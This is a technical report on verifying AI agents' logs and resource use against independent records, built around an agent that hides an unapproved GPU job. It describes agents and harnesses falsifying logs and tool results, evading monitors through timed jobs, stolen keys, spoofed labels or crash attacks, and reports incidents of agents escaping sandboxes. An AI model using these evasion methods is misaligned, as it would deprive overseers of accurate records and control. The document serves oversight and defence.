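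Approvals need an independent record too. If only the agent's own interface recorded that someone clicked "approve", the auditor can't be sure anyone did. The record also has to include the details that the policy requires someone to approve. An approval for "job C" that gives no amount wouldn't show that anyone had agreed to 30 GPU-hours.

The paper recommends agreeing on four things before anyone looks at the records: the policy and its version, the actions and period the claim covers, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. For example, "The agent's jobs between Monday and Sunday used at most 100 GPU-hours, according to the cluster owner's records" is much easier to check than "The agent kept to its budget," which is too vague. The paper does not test this method.

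### What current frameworks record

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much someone who wasn't present can learn from an agent's log. It calls a record hearsay if the only evidence for it comes from the harness that wrote it.

In an audit of sixteen agent frameworks, including Codex, Gemini CLI, OpenHands and Cline, none kept a tamper-evident record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that ran the agent. Thirteen received no credit. The other three received partial credit for an append-only audit log, but in each case the framework itself wrote the log. One of the three also computed a checksum over its own record.

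Claude Sonnet 5, a language model, read the source code and had to cite a file and line for each verdict. A model from another company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen frameworks and gave the last one partial credit, which human reviewers then rejected. A separate human check of other properties fell just short of the agreement rate the researchers had set in advance, so they based no claims on those properties. The main finding therefore rests mostly on two models, though neither found a framework that qualified. The audit excluded Claude Code because its source code wasn't public.

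### False logs with valid hash chains

Dai and colleagues then added a hash chain to the log of Aider, a coding agent, and made its harness write false logs. In 14 runs the harness left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence that the model never produced. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs.

The false text was certain to pass the chain check because the harness computed the chain from it. The experiment shows that a false log can pass, but it doesn't measure how often harnesses write false logs.

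A harness can also leave things out by design. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts only one tool call per turn. If the model sends more than one in a reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply and prompts the model for a single call, but logs neither the reply nor the rejection. Its log also omits calls that contain an argument it rejects. Calls were missing from the logs of 19 of its 28 runs with GPT-5.5.

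These logs omit the tokens the model spent on refused replies, so an operator who added up token use from them would get too low a figure. The logs contain nothing false and give no sign of a gap. Across all harnesses, the researchers found that 33 of the 365 logs they had not altered were misleading, and nearly all of those 33 came from SWE-agent.

### Can a careful reader spot the changes?

Readers often miss alterations to logs. In one experiment, five harnesses each ran fourteen programming tasks twice, which produced 140 logs. The researchers copied 115 of these and made one change to each copy, either removing or rewriting something or adding something that never happened. Three language models and twenty people then judged whether each log had been altered. Three people read each copy, and their majority vote counted as the human verdict.

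| Reader | Altered logs flagged | Unaltered logs flagged | Logs flagged when something was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% | 22% |
| People | 37% | 10% | 35% |

Gemini caught the most alterations, but it also flagged two in five unaltered logs. The gap between the rate of catching alterations and the rate of flagging unaltered logs is about 44 percentage points for both Gemini and Claude, so Gemini seems to have been more likely to flag any log, but no better than Claude at telling altered logs from unaltered ones. DeepSeek flagged logs with a missing item about as often as unaltered ones.

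If tampering were rare, most of the logs Claude flagged would be unaltered, even though its false-alarm rate is low. For example, if 10 out of 1,000 logs had been altered, Claude would correctly flag about five and wrongly flag about 51.

The researchers improved their alteration method over five rounds, until Claude could no longer reliably pick the altered copy when it saw both versions side by side. Readers would probably catch more of the damage done by a crude clean-up script.

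With the logs, the models correctly named the software fault in 74% to 91% of runs, compared with at most 17% when they saw only the final code. But when the researchers asked them to quote the passages behind their answers and report whether anything besides the agent's own words supported each one, the models reported such support for 87% to 96% of the passages. A mechanical check found it for only 41% to 69%. An operator who asks a model to review a log should therefore be wary when it reports that its evidence is well supported.

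### Comparing the log with an independent record

Every harness has to call the model and act on its environment, so Dai and colleagues built their independent record around those two actions. A proxy logs each request to the model and each reply. A second recorder logs every process that starts and every file that changes. The harness can't write to either part of this record. Another program copies the harness's log while the harness is writing it, which exposes later edits to the file.

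Software then compares the two accounts. It looks for items in the independent record that are missing from the log, which could reveal that the harness had left out the model's request to start job C. It also looks for items in the log that have no counterpart in the independent record, such as an invented reply or a changed test result.

The software needs a short rule for each log format to split the log into comparable pieces, and a list of exemptions for text that the harness legitimately writes.

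On the 28 deliberately false Aider logs, the two checks found every omission and every invented sentence. The researchers then tested the checks on altered logs from new runs. The software processed one log at a time, without the original for comparison. The last column shows false alarms from the reverse check.

| Logs | Alterations found | Unaltered logs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Five harnesses with DeepSeek V4 Pro | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115 at first, 1 of 115 after more exemptions |
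| Three harnesses with GPT-5.5, all rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| The other two harnesses, run later under the same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The researchers wrote some of the exemptions after reading the DeepSeek logs, which makes that result less convincing. They avoided this problem in the GPT-5.5 test by committing every rule before the first run. The query correctly reported omissions in 15 of the 84 unaltered logs, where SWE-agent had dropped the missing calls.

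The researchers tested whether the reverse check raised no false alarms only because it accepted every log. They compared 199 unaltered logs with the independent records of different runs, and the check flagged all 199.

They also gave a model the rules, the exemptions and the independent record, and asked it to add false text that the checks would miss. It made 100 attempts in two rounds of 50. The 65 attempts that used newly written text all failed. The other 35 reused a genuine sentence from the same log, and all 35 passed the original check, which tested only whether the sentence had a counterpart. An agent could exploit the same gap by copying a genuine approval for job B and presenting it as a second approval.

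A stricter check closes this gap by letting each item in the independent record match only one item in the log. The researchers corrected this check after the first round, and in the second round it caught all 50 attempts, even though the attacking model knew about the correction. It also wrongly flagged 2 of 21 unaltered Cline logs that the original check had accepted.

### When the harness lies to the model too

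A record of the conversation with the model can't reveal that the harness falsified data before sending it to the model. Dai and colleagues tested this in 14 runs with software that changed a failing test's output to show a pass. Both the model and the log received the false result, so the log matched the model traffic. A model that examined the independent record was also misled.

The environment-side recorder had captured the test's exit code, a number that shows whether a program succeeded. It exposed the lie in all 11 runs that had a failing result to change, and it raised no alarm in 14 honest runs.

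In July 2026, some of OpenAI's agents similarly falsified tool results before the results reached the transcript. A record of the processes that actually ran, stored where the agents couldn't access it, could have exposed the false entries.

### Checking the independent record

In this study, the operator controls the independent record and could rewrite it. A model provider may keep its own copies of the requests and replies, which the operator can't change. The researchers retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls from the 84 GPT-5.5 runs. Every copy matched the independent record byte for byte, and the checks gave the same results with either set of records.

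This shows that an outside auditor could use the provider's copies, at least with that provider. Nobody had tampered with the independent record, so it wasn't a test against a dishonest operator. The provider sees only the model traffic, so an auditor can't use its copies to confirm which processes ran on the host.

### Can an agent do what the harness did?

The adversary in this study is the harness, which may omit, invent or change anything in its log. An agent with write access can be treated as the same adversary if it can change the harness or the log but not the independent record.

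An agent with file access meets the first condition if the harness runs under the same account and the agent can write to the harness's program files. An agent that can edit only the log file can still produce the same kinds of false log afterwards, and the comparison doesn't depend on who made the change.

An agent with administrator access controls the harness and may also control the independent recorder. If the program that records processes runs on the agent's host, the agent can stop it or feed it false events, so the recorder has to run outside the host, for instance in the hypervisor. An agent with account access might be able to change the independent record through the operator's database. In the GPT-5.5 runs, the researchers used separate database accounts and blocked every network route except the logging proxy, so the harness could neither write to the independent record nor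 go around the proxy. No other outside connection succeeded in any of the 84 runs. These measures wouldn't necessarily stop an agent that controlled the recorder's host or held the database credentials.

An agent that can't change the harness or the log can still lie in its own messages. If the model writes that job C used 3 GPU-hours, an uncompromised harness logs that sentence and the proxy records the same words. The matching records prove only that the model made the statement.

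The study didn't test whether an agent could plant false text in the independent record. The attacking model added text to finished logs, whereas a live agent helps create the record because it writes the model's replies. It might put a false sentence in a genuine reply and later insert the same sentence elsewhere in the log, where it would match the record. A check that also compared each item's type and position might catch this.

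### What the comparison can miss

The tasks in the study lasted at most seven minutes, so the results may not carry over to an agent that works for a week and has time to study the recorder. The researchers used five harnesses and fourteen tasks, but they tested deliberate false logging on only one harness and lying to the model on another. They also assumed the operator was honest, except in the comparison with the provider's copies.

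Some events don't cross either boundary. The last tool output of a run never goes back to the model, so the proxy doesn't record it. If the log's copy of that output shows that job C used 3 GPU-hours instead of 30, the reverse check can't detect the error. The recorder on the host might show that the program finished successfully, but it doesn't store the program's output. The checks also skip the prompts that the harness writes, because no independent source exists for them.

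A log is especially likely to miss resource use when the work runs on other machines. The independent record might show the model's request for job C and the host's command to submit it. But the job would run on the cluster's GPUs, so neither recorder would measure how long they were busy. The operator would need a separate meter to learn that the job used 30 GPU-hours.

### What do the rules require?

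Neither of the main texts on this subject specifies who must write the log. *Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetimes. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system after it goes on the market and while it is in use.

These requirements will take effect on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk under Annex I, which covers products under existing EU safety laws. Whether an agent that runs GPU jobs is high-risk depends on its purpose or the product it belongs to.

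The article doesn't mention tamper evidence or an independent record, so its wording seems to allow a log written entirely by the agent's own harness. It sets minimum log contents only for certain biometric systems, which must record when each use started and ended, among other things. Those minimum contents don't include computing time or money spent.

The technical draft, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), is stricter about tampering: "Audit records MUST be tamper-evident". It requires durable logs of authorisation decisions and of any later steps to restrict access. Each log must record the agent, anyone it acts for, the resource or tool, the requested action, the decision, the time and any risk assessment that influenced the decision. Like the lists in Agent Flight Recorder and the Singapore document, this one has no field for quantity.

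The draft places these duties on "deployments", without naming the component that must write the log or an outside party that must be able to check it. An operator could argue that a hash chain computed by the harness is enough. The draft comes closer to requiring an independent writer for approvals, because a confirmation in the agent's own interface doesn't count as authorisation unless it is tied to a verifiable grant from a separate authorisation server. That server would be a natural place to keep the approval log, but the draft doesn't require this.

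The draft is not a finished standard and creates no legal duty. An IETF working group has adopted the work by Kasselman and colleagues and replaced their July version with its own draft. According to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, the new version still requires tamper-evident records and still doesn't require the log to include the details that determine an action's effect, such as the recipient of an email.

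Another draft on auditing agents, also published through the IETF, has each participant in an interaction generate its own records. This could provide several accounts to compare, though the draft makes logging by an independent third party optional.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* proposes guidance that the operator of each deployment should name a second writer for every class of consequential action and routinely compare the two records. In the GPU example, the operator could name the cluster's owner as the second writer for jobs and the authorisation server for approvals.

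## Who should measure the agent's resource use?

The supplier of a resource should normally measure how much of it an agent uses. An agent can't use GPU time, storage or model tokens unless something outside it provides them, and a cluster that assigns ten GPUs to a job has to track them to schedule the next one. Most other actions don't produce such a count. For example, an agent that reads a file it shouldn't doesn't use up anything a supplier has to track. The operator still needs the agent's log for what the supplier can't know, such as why a job ran and who approved it.

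A meter that measures use without relying on the agent's report also requires trust. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), on the role of computing providers in AI regulation, points out that every provider must have internal systems that record usage accurately, but no major provider publishes its exact procedures for measuring and invoicing it. *Consumer Side Resource Accounting in the Cloud* (2011) raised the question of whether the provider, the consumer or a third party should take the measurements. Utilities commonly provide meters that their customers trust, but the paper found no equivalent for cloud services.

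Tople, Park and colleagues (2019) observe in *VERICOUNT* that cloud providers and their clients both have an incentive to manipulate claims about usage. The provider's incentive makes its record more useful for catching an agent, because a dishonest provider would probably add hours to the bill. Its record is therefore unlikely to leave out job C, though it might include hours the agent never used.

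### Meters on the machines

The kernel of the agent's host counts the processor time of each process. On Linux, container accounting adds up the time used by all the processes in a container, including any they start, so an agent can't lower the total by handing work to a second program. The counts are available almost immediately and are accurate to well under a second. They usually disappear with the container, so a collector elsewhere has to read them while the agent is running.

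These counts are useful mainly for agents that compute locally. For job C they would show almost nothing, because the cluster does the work.

GPU telemetry comes from the driver on the machine that contains the GPU. It typically reports utilization, memory use and power draw about once a second. Utilization usually means the share of a short period in which the GPU was running anything at all, so a job that uses a small part of the chip can look like full use. *Governing Through the Cloud* describes how the flow of data to and from the GPU's memory can help estimate the number of operations, and how power consumption reflects both computing and data transfer. Readings from a power meter outside the machine would be hard for an agent to falsify, but they couldn't separate one agent's jobs from another's.

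An administrator inside a virtual machine can't alter the hypervisor's figures for the machine's resource use. Those figures also show how much processor time and memory the machine physically gets, which can differ from what it appears to have. Jin, Seol and colleagues explain in *Hardware-Assisted Secure Resource Accounting under a Vulnerable Hypervisor* that virtualisation tries to hide this difference. If the hypervisor assigns a whole GPU to one virtual machine, it can record how long the machine held the GPU but usually not how hard the GPU worked.

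### The cloud provider's bill

A cloud bill can be detailed, but it arrives late. Providers charge for on-demand machines by units ranging from seconds to hours, according to *Governing Through the Cloud*. AWS's *Cost and Usage Report (CUR) 2.0* lets the customer choose hourly, daily or monthly line items. AWS refreshes the report at least once a day and may still update it in the first two weeks after the billing period ends, according to its *Understanding export delivery*. AWS says of an earlier version that a new customer may wait up to 24 hours for the first report. If job C runs on Sunday evening, it may not appear in the report until Monday night.

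AWS delivers the report to the customer's own storage, where an agent with account access could edit it. The customer can choose whether each refresh overwrites the previous report or creates new files. New files take more space, but they let the operator see what changed between refreshes. If the customer chooses overwriting, the next refresh would replace any copy the agent had altered, but an alteration made after the final refresh would remain. The operator should send the report to an account the agent can't use, or fetch the figures again from AWS before relying on them.

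Some organisations monitor their cloud use before the bill arrives. *HEPCloud, a New Paradigm for HEP Facilities* (2017) describes how Fermilab, a US physics laboratory, ran part of its computing on Amazon's cloud. Every hour, a program polled Amazon's monitoring interface and recorded how many machines of each type were running, for which group and account, and at what price. Fermilab separately processed billing data from the company that sold it the service, tracked the remaining balance and set alarms for unexpectedly fast spending. That company also gave Fermilab a second hourly source, a report on all use of Amazon's services.

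A bill may also reflect the resources allocated rather than those used. *Demystifying Serverless Costs on Public Platforms* (2025) examines a billing model for services that run short programs without the customer managing any machines. Under this model, customers pay for the resources allocated to a program for as long as it runs, and programs rarely use all of their allocation. The paper doesn't claim that charging only for consumption would be better, since memory set aside for one program affects how many others the provider can fit on a machine. GPU-hours usually measure allocation too. Ten GPUs reserved for three hours count as 30 GPU-hours even if they sit idle, so an accurate log of busy time would show less.

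### The model provider's token counts

Anthropic's *Usage and Cost API* reports an organisation's token use by the minute, hour or day, and the data typically appears within five minutes of a request. OpenAI's *Usage* reference lists the same three intervals. Anthropic reports costs only by the day, so an operator who wants a quick alarm has to monitor token use and estimate the cost from it.

Anthropic's usage and cost reports are both incomplete. Code execution appears only in the cost report, and Priority Tier requests appear only in the usage report. OpenAI warns that its usage and cost figures may not match perfectly because it records them slightly differently, and it recommends the cost figures for financial purposes.

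The agent's side usually keeps its own token counts. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets common names for monitoring data, and OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* page lists the fields for tokens, which have since moved to a separate set of documents. Some of the fields overlap:

| Field | Example | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | 100 | total input |
| Input tokens read from a cache | 50 | already in the 100 |
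| Input tokens written to a cache | 25 | already in the 100 |
| Output tokens | 180 | total output |
| Output tokens used for reasoning | 50 | already in the 180 |

This call used 280 tokens, but a program that added all five fields would get 405. Anthropic's report would split the same call's input into 25 uncached, 50 cached and 25 cache-creation tokens, which the operator would have to add. OpenAI's input total already includes both kinds of cached tokens. Differences like these can create a large gap between two records even if neither has been falsified.

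OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI metrics* requires software to report billable tokens when a system provides both used and billable counts, which makes the count easier to compare with an invoice. But the page defines this as a client metric, so the harness often records it. The count is then part of the agent's own report, even if it came from the provider, because an agent that can alter the harness can change the number before it is logged.

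### Gateways and network records

A gateway can count each agent's tokens without delay, either by reading the count in the provider's reply or by computing it itself, but it can't count tokens from requests that bypass it.

Network flow records help find those requests. A router or a cloud network writes one record for each connection, or for each interval of a long one. Each record lists the two addresses, the times and the number of bytes, and typically arrives within minutes. It doesn't include the content, so 2 MB sent to a model provider could be one long document or a thousand short questions. Flow records therefore can't replace a token meter, but they can show that the agent's host contacted a provider where the operator has no account.

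An agent's access affects these meters differently than it affects the log. The table covers a setup where the agent's host, the cluster and the gateway are separate machines, and the agent's cloud credentials have broad permissions.

| Meter | Administrator access to the agent's host | Account access |
|---|---|---|
| Process and container accounting | can stop or falsify it | no added control |
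| GPU telemetry on the cluster | no control | can falsify it if the credentials give administrator rights there |
| Hypervisor | no control | can stop the operator from collecting its figures |
| Cloud provider's bill | no control | can alter the delivered copy, but not the provider's own record |
| Model provider's token counts | no control | can spend under another key, but not change the counts |
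| Gateway's request log | can avoid it if another route exists | can alter it if the credentials cover the gateway |
| Flow records | no control | can switch them off |

An agent with only file access can't alter any of these meters if the operator has set permissions correctly, but it may still be able to bypass the gateway.

### Comparing 100 with 130

Suppose each of the agent's jobs ran on ten GPUs, and its log for the week shows 100 GPU-hours while the cluster's record shows 130. The operator first converts both records to the same unit and time zone, then matches them job by job.

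| Job | Agent's log | Cluster's record | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 40 | match |
| B | 60 | 60 | match |
| C | no entry | 30 | missing from the log |

The operator should check the cluster's record against the log and the log against the cluster's record, as Dai and colleagues did with logs and independent records. The first check shows that job C is missing from the log. A job that appears only in the log may have run elsewhere or not at all, or the cluster may not have reported it yet.

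Comparing only the totals would be weaker. If the agent logged job B as 90 GPU-hours, both totals would be 130 and job C would remain hidden. The operator would know about the overrun but look for its cause in an approved job.

Rounding can't explain a gap of 30 GPU-hours. Rounding each job up to the next minute would add less than 20 GPU-minutes to jobs A and B combined, and rounding up to the next hour would add less than 20 GPU-hours. An operator should base each job's tolerance on the supplier's rounding rule, because a tolerance of 5% of the weekly total would let an unapproved job of 6 GPU-hours pass every week.

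Idle time could explain the gap. If the cluster kept the ten GPUs reserved for three hours after job B finished, it would count 130 GPU-hours even if there were no job C. The extra 30 would then probably appear on job B's line, which is another reason to compare individual jobs.

A delay in the supplier's record can hide the gap. If the supplier hasn't recorded Sunday's job by Monday morning, both records show 100 and the check passes. The operator can compare the records early to catch problems quickly, but should compare them again once the supplier's figures are final.

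Time zones cause similar trouble. OpenAI's *Exporting monthly usage details from the API Usage Dashboard* lists mismatched dates among the reasons an invoice may not agree with exported data, because the export uses UTC. A cluster that keeps its records in UTC could have the same problem. If an operator in California started job C at 5 p.m. on a Sunday in summer, the cluster would record it on Monday and count it towards the following week's allowance. OpenAI also tells customers to check that they have included every billed project and exported each organisation on the invoice separately. Its enterprise invoices have not included detailed API costs since April 2026, so enterprise customers need the export to check those costs.

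*A Peer to Peer Protocol for Online Dispute Resolution over Storage Consumption* (2009) proposes automating such comparisons. The provider records the user, the request number, the number of bytes, and the times when each request was stamped and received. It also calculates the average delay between the two times, which could help explain why the two sides counted a request in different periods. The provider's software then compares its figures with the consumer's and negotiates over differences. An operator worried about its own agent would have to prevent the agent from controlling the consumer's negotiation software, or the agent could agree to a false figure.

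Once these explanations are ruled out, the gap shows that the cluster charged the operator's account for 30 GPU-hours that are missing from the log. It doesn't show who started the job, or whether someone deleted the entry or the harness never wrote it, though an earlier anchor for three entries would point to deletion. It also doesn't show whether anyone approved the job, since neither record of hours contains approvals.

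### Which agent used it?

If three agents share an account, the supplier's record may show 130 GPU-hours without showing which agent used the extra 30. Each agent therefore needs its own identity with the supplier. Anthropic lets organisations group usage by fields that include API key, workspace and service account, and OpenAI lets them group it by project, user and API key.

Giving each agent its own API key may not be enough to separate their usage. OpenAI records some kinds of usage, including file storage for searches and code interpreter sessions, by project but not by key. If two agents have separate keys in the same project, the operator can tell which agent used which tokens, but can't divide this other usage between them. Giving each agent its own project avoids the problem. Anthropic doesn't associate requests made through its web console's playground with any key, so the operator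 should investigate usage without a key instead of leaving it out of the comparison.

The supplier should derive the identity from the credential. Many systems also accept labels written by the caller, and an agent that can write labels can attribute job C to another team. OpenTelemetry has fields for an agent's identifier, name and version, and describes the name as provided by the application. These fields help sort records, but an agent that controls the harness can put anything in them. If an operator has to use labels, a gateway or the cluster's scheduler should remove any that came with the request and add its own after the request leaves the agent's host.

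Separate identities help only if agents can't use each other's. An agent that finds another agent's key in a shared settings file can spend under that agent's name, and the total across all agents will still match the bill. Comparing each agent's log with the usage billed to its key would reveal this, because some charges would have no matching entries in that agent's log. Agents can't take each other's keys if the gateway holds all of them and never gives them out.

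If sub-agents use their parent's key, the supplier can't distinguish them. This may not matter for a budget, since the parent's allowance should cover them. But to find out which sub-agent started job C, the operator needs a separate credential for each one, or a scheduler that records which process submitted the job.

Anthropic's usage report, for example, requires an administrator credential. The operator should keep such credentials on the machine that makes the comparison, because an agent that had one could at least see what the operator sees and time its resource use accordingly.

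### Use that never reaches the meter

A supplier counts only what it supplies to the operator's account. If an agent runs job C with a stolen key, the 30 GPU-hours appear on the key owner's bill, and the operator's log and invoice still agree at 100 GPU-hours. In July 2026, some of OpenAI's agents worked from a cloud customer's sandbox that they had taken over, so any computing time they used there would presumably have counted against that customer. Free trials, public web services and computers lent by other agents don't appear on the operator's bill either. Flow records may show these connections, and allowing only approved destinations prevents many of them. An agent can still use a stolen key with an approved provider, because the request goes to the same address as one made with the agent's own key.

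Bills also don't show when an agent uses idle capacity. *Governing Through the Cloud* notes that customers can reserve machines for days or months. They then pay the same price whether or not the machines are in use, so an agent could run job C on reserved GPUs without changing the bill, even if it delays another job. The same is true of a cluster that the operator owns. In both cases the operator needs the scheduler's job records or GPU telemetry, because nobody else has a financial reason to measure use.

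Meters that sample usage can miss short bursts. For example, if a monitor counts running machines once an hour, an agent that rents 50 GPUs for 36 minutes between two counts uses 30 GPU-hours, and the monitor misses all of them unless the supplier also lists machines that have already stopped. Fermilab's program recorded when and why machines had stopped, which reduces this risk.

Sampling can also fail inside a single computer. Older operating systems often measured each program's processor time by checking which program was running at each tick of a clock, many times a second. In 2007, Tsafrir and others showed that a program without administrator rights could run between ticks and pause just before each one, using most of the processor's time while the system recorded almost none. Modern systems can time each program directly, which prevents this trick, but any meter that samples at predictable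 moments has the same weakness.

A running total is safer than a series of samples. If a meter adds up GPU time continuously, a reading taken an hour late still includes everything since the previous reading, as long as nobody has reset the meter. If sampling is unavoidable, random sampling times are harder for the agent to plan around than fixed ones.

### Can anyone check the supplier's count?

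Research on this question, usually called verifiable resource accounting, mostly concerns customers who distrust their cloud provider. *Verifiable resource accounting for cloud computing services* (Sekar and Maniatis, 2011) argued that customers should be able to confirm both that their programs physically used the resources on the bill and that an agreed policy justified that use. Job C passes the first test because the GPUs ran, but it fails the second.

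Later designs move the measurement into a component that both sides can trust. In 2013, Chen and others placed a small monitor beneath the provider's software to observe what each virtual machine received. Jin and colleagues relied on hardware support to keep the records of processor time and memory accurate even if the hypervisor had security flaws. Tople and colleagues used hardware and software isolation to protect a meter for Linux containers and to let either side refute a false claim.

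In *S-FaaS* (2018), an enclave in the processor measures a short program's resource use and signs the result. The program also outputs a tag, which its owner can use to check that each measurement belongs to a genuine request. Without the tag, a dishonest provider could run the program extra times and charge for the useless work. An operator could use the same idea to separate approved jobs from others, as long as the agent can't produce valid tags for jobs nobody requested.

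*Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) considers billing for model tokens across a chain of four parties: a user, the harness, a broker that chooses a model provider for each call, and the provider. The harness can make extra calls, the broker can charge for an expensive model while using a cheaper one, and the provider can inflate the token count. Checking receipts one at a time doesn't catch every fraud. Suppose two genuine calls cost 5 cents and 2 cents, and the broker lists the 5-cent receipt twice and omits the other. Both lines have valid signatures and the sum is correct, but the user pays 10 cents instead of 7.

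Their system, TokenProv, works in four main steps:

1. The user signs a policy that limits the models, the number of calls, the tokens and the spending.
2. The harness gives each call a new identifier. Both sides sign when the harness hands the call to the broker, and again when the broker hands it to the provider.
3. The provider signs a receipt with the token counts and the charge.
4. An auditor matches every call the provider accepted to exactly one receipt, checks the charges against the policy and recomputes the bill.

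In the example, the second call has a signed handover but no receipt, and the first has two receipts, so the audit fails. Both parties to a handover keep a copy and can submit it directly, so a broker can't hide a call just by leaving it off the bill.

In tests with five models, TokenProv ran at 94.4% to 107.4% of normal throughput and added 54 to 66 milliseconds of processing outside the model to each request. These figures are for receipts that the provider only signs. A signature shows what the provider claimed. To show that the count matches what the model did, the provider also has to supply a cryptographic proof or run the count in protected hardware. The provider can postpone the proofs until an audit, which in a test with eight calls and proofs of limited scope cut the time spent during the calls from 1.20 seconds to 8.65 milliseconds.

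The auditor rejected all 1,600 attack queries with valid signatures. But the guarantees Du and colleagues prove cover only the evidence the auditor receives. If an agent that controls the harness calls a different provider with a stolen key, nobody in the chain signs anything and the audit passes. TokenProv also doesn't check whether calls were worthwhile, so an agent could waste the whole budget on repeated questions and still receive a correct bill.

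For most operators, the supplier's ordinary records will be enough to catch an agent that hides its resource use, because the agent can't alter them and the supplier has no reason to protect the agent. The more elaborate designs are worthwhile when the operator also suspects the supplier, or when the supplier's own agents run the meters.

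## How soon is tampering noticed, and what should follow?

An operator learns of tampering only when someone checks the log, so an agent that has hidden a job can keep using resources until the tampering is found and the response is complete. With eight GPUs, a check every six hours and half an hour to respond, it could use up to 52 GPU-hours. Checking more often is usually the easiest way to lower that figure, provided the check runs where the agent can't interfere with it.

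In *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, the commentator Zvi blames OpenAI's slow discovery of the July 2026 attack on a lack of checking. His best guess, from public information available before OpenAI's technical report, is that a model started trying to leave its sandbox on 9 July and OpenAI discovered the attack between 18 and 20 July. He also quotes Harry Booth, who wrote that models under evaluation ran on a separate system without monitoring by default.

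### Where to run the check

An agent with administrator access can replace a verification program that runs on its own host, or give the unmodified program an old, intact copy of the log with a matching head. A "valid" result from that host is therefore little more reliable than the agent's own word. A "broken" result is more informative, since an agent with something to hide has little reason to fake it.

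The check should run on a separate machine, under an account the agent can't use, with a copy of the program that never passed through the agent's host. The program should read the entries from the off-host copy of the log and take the head and entry count from the anchor. If there is no off-host copy, the program has to fetch the log from the agent's host, but it can still check entries up to the anchor.

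Someone other than the team that deploys the agent should receive the results of the check. With a plain hash chain, the cluster's owner or a customer can also repeat the check. Help Net Security notes that halo-record's check needs no key, no account and no permission from the agent's vendor. With a keyed chain, the machine that runs the check needs as much protection as the program that writes the log.

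A check that never ran can look like one that found nothing wrong, so the checking machine should report successes as well as failures, and the recipient should treat a missing report as a failure. The operator can test the alarm by altering one entry in a spare copy of the log and running the check on it.

Each run should also compare the log with the supplier's usage record, to catch jobs that the harness never logged.

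### How much the agent can use before anyone acts

The most an agent can use before the operator stops it is

U = r × (d + c + a)

where r is its highest possible rate of use, d is the delay before the usage record becomes available, c is the time between checks and a is the time needed to respond. In the worst case, the record arrives just after a check, so the operator has to wait a full interval for the next one. With eight GPUs, no reporting delay, a check every 6 hours and a response time of half an hour, U = 8 × (0 + 6 + 0.5) = 52 GPU-hours.

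| Arrangement | Calculation | Most the agent can use |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 8 × (0 + 6 + 0.5) | 52 GPU-hours |
| Immediate response | 8 × (0 + 6 + 0) | 48 GPU-hours |
| Hourly check | 8 × (0 + 1 + 0.5) | 12 GPU-hours |
| Check every 10 minutes | 8 × (0 + 0.17 + 0.5) | about 5 GPU-hours |
| Hourly check of a bill that arrives a day late | 8 × (24 + 1 + 0.5) | 204 GPU-hours |

A computer can verify a small log in seconds, so checking hourly instead of every six hours takes almost no extra compute and saves 40 GPU-hours. Paying people to be ready to respond instantly at any hour would save only 4. Once checks are less than half an hour apart, the response accounts for more of the delay than the wait for the next check, and the operator should consider automating its first steps. If the only usage record is a bill that arrives late, frequent checks hardly help, and the operator needs a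 faster source, such as the cluster's job list.

The calculation must use the highest rate at which the agent could consume GPU time, even if it normally uses less. An agent that can rent 80 GPUs could use 520 GPU-hours under the original arrangement. A quota enforced by the cluster would limit it to eight GPUs.

Job C ran for three hours on ten GPUs. If it started at a random time, a check every six hours would have an even chance of happening while it ran. An agent that knew the schedule could start just after one check and finish well before the next. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), a design for long-lived personal agents, randomises its audits on the grounds that predictable ones are "equivalent to no audit for a gaming agent". That claim seems too strong for a log stored out of the agent's reach, because even a late check would find job C there. But random timing makes it harder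 to finish a job between checks.

But randomising every check would weaken the bound. With one check at a random moment in each six-hour block, nearly 12 hours could pass between two checks, which raises the maximum to 100 GPU-hours. It's better to keep the regular checks and add a few random ones.

The formula also assumes that a check finds every fault present. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who inspects 8 of 20 controls and spots a fault in an inspected control 80% of the time. The chance of catching a particular fault is 0.8 × 8/20 = 0.32 in one audit and 1 − 0.68<sup>3</sup> = 0.686 over three. If a six-hourly review of jobs had the same 32% chance of finding job C, the operator would need eight reviews for a 95% chance of finding it. Eight GPUs could use 388 GPU-hours in that time. A program can check every entry in a chain, so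 sampling makes sense only for questions that require judgement, such as whether an approval covered a job.

Actual delays vary widely. Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer* reports that monitoring at the UK's AI Security Institute detected unusual data leaving a test system, and staff contained the problem within an hour. An OpenAI agent accessed non-public files on an Australian government portal on 18 June 2026, but the agency concerned, Services Australia, didn't hear about it until 10 September. That date doesn't show when OpenAI itself found out. Eight GPUs running for the 12 weeks between those dates would use about 16,000 GPU-hours.

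### Crash or tampering?

A failed check doesn't prove that anyone tampered with the log. When a host crashes, it loses any entries still in temporary memory, and an entry it was writing may not match its fingerprint. An agent could exploit this by deleting job C's entry and then crashing the machine. Blass and Noubir described this attack in 2017 and showed that existing secure logs were vulnerable to it, according to *Secure Logging with Security against Adaptive Crash Attack* (Avizheh, Safavi-Naini and Li, 2019).

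Changing the key after every log entry doesn't reliably distinguish tampering from an accidental crash. To update a key, the host writes the new one and deletes the old one, but the operating system may reverse the order. A crash between the two steps can then leave no key. An attacker can produce the same result by shortening the log, deleting the key and crashing the host.

After any crash, the verifier has to accept that some entries may be missing. Avizheh and colleagues treat the last cs entries on disk as unreliable, where cs is the number of entries temporary memory can hold. They also allow for up to cs more entries that may never have reached the disk. Job C's entry is the last in the log, so even with cs = 1 the verifier would accept that a crash could have caused its loss.

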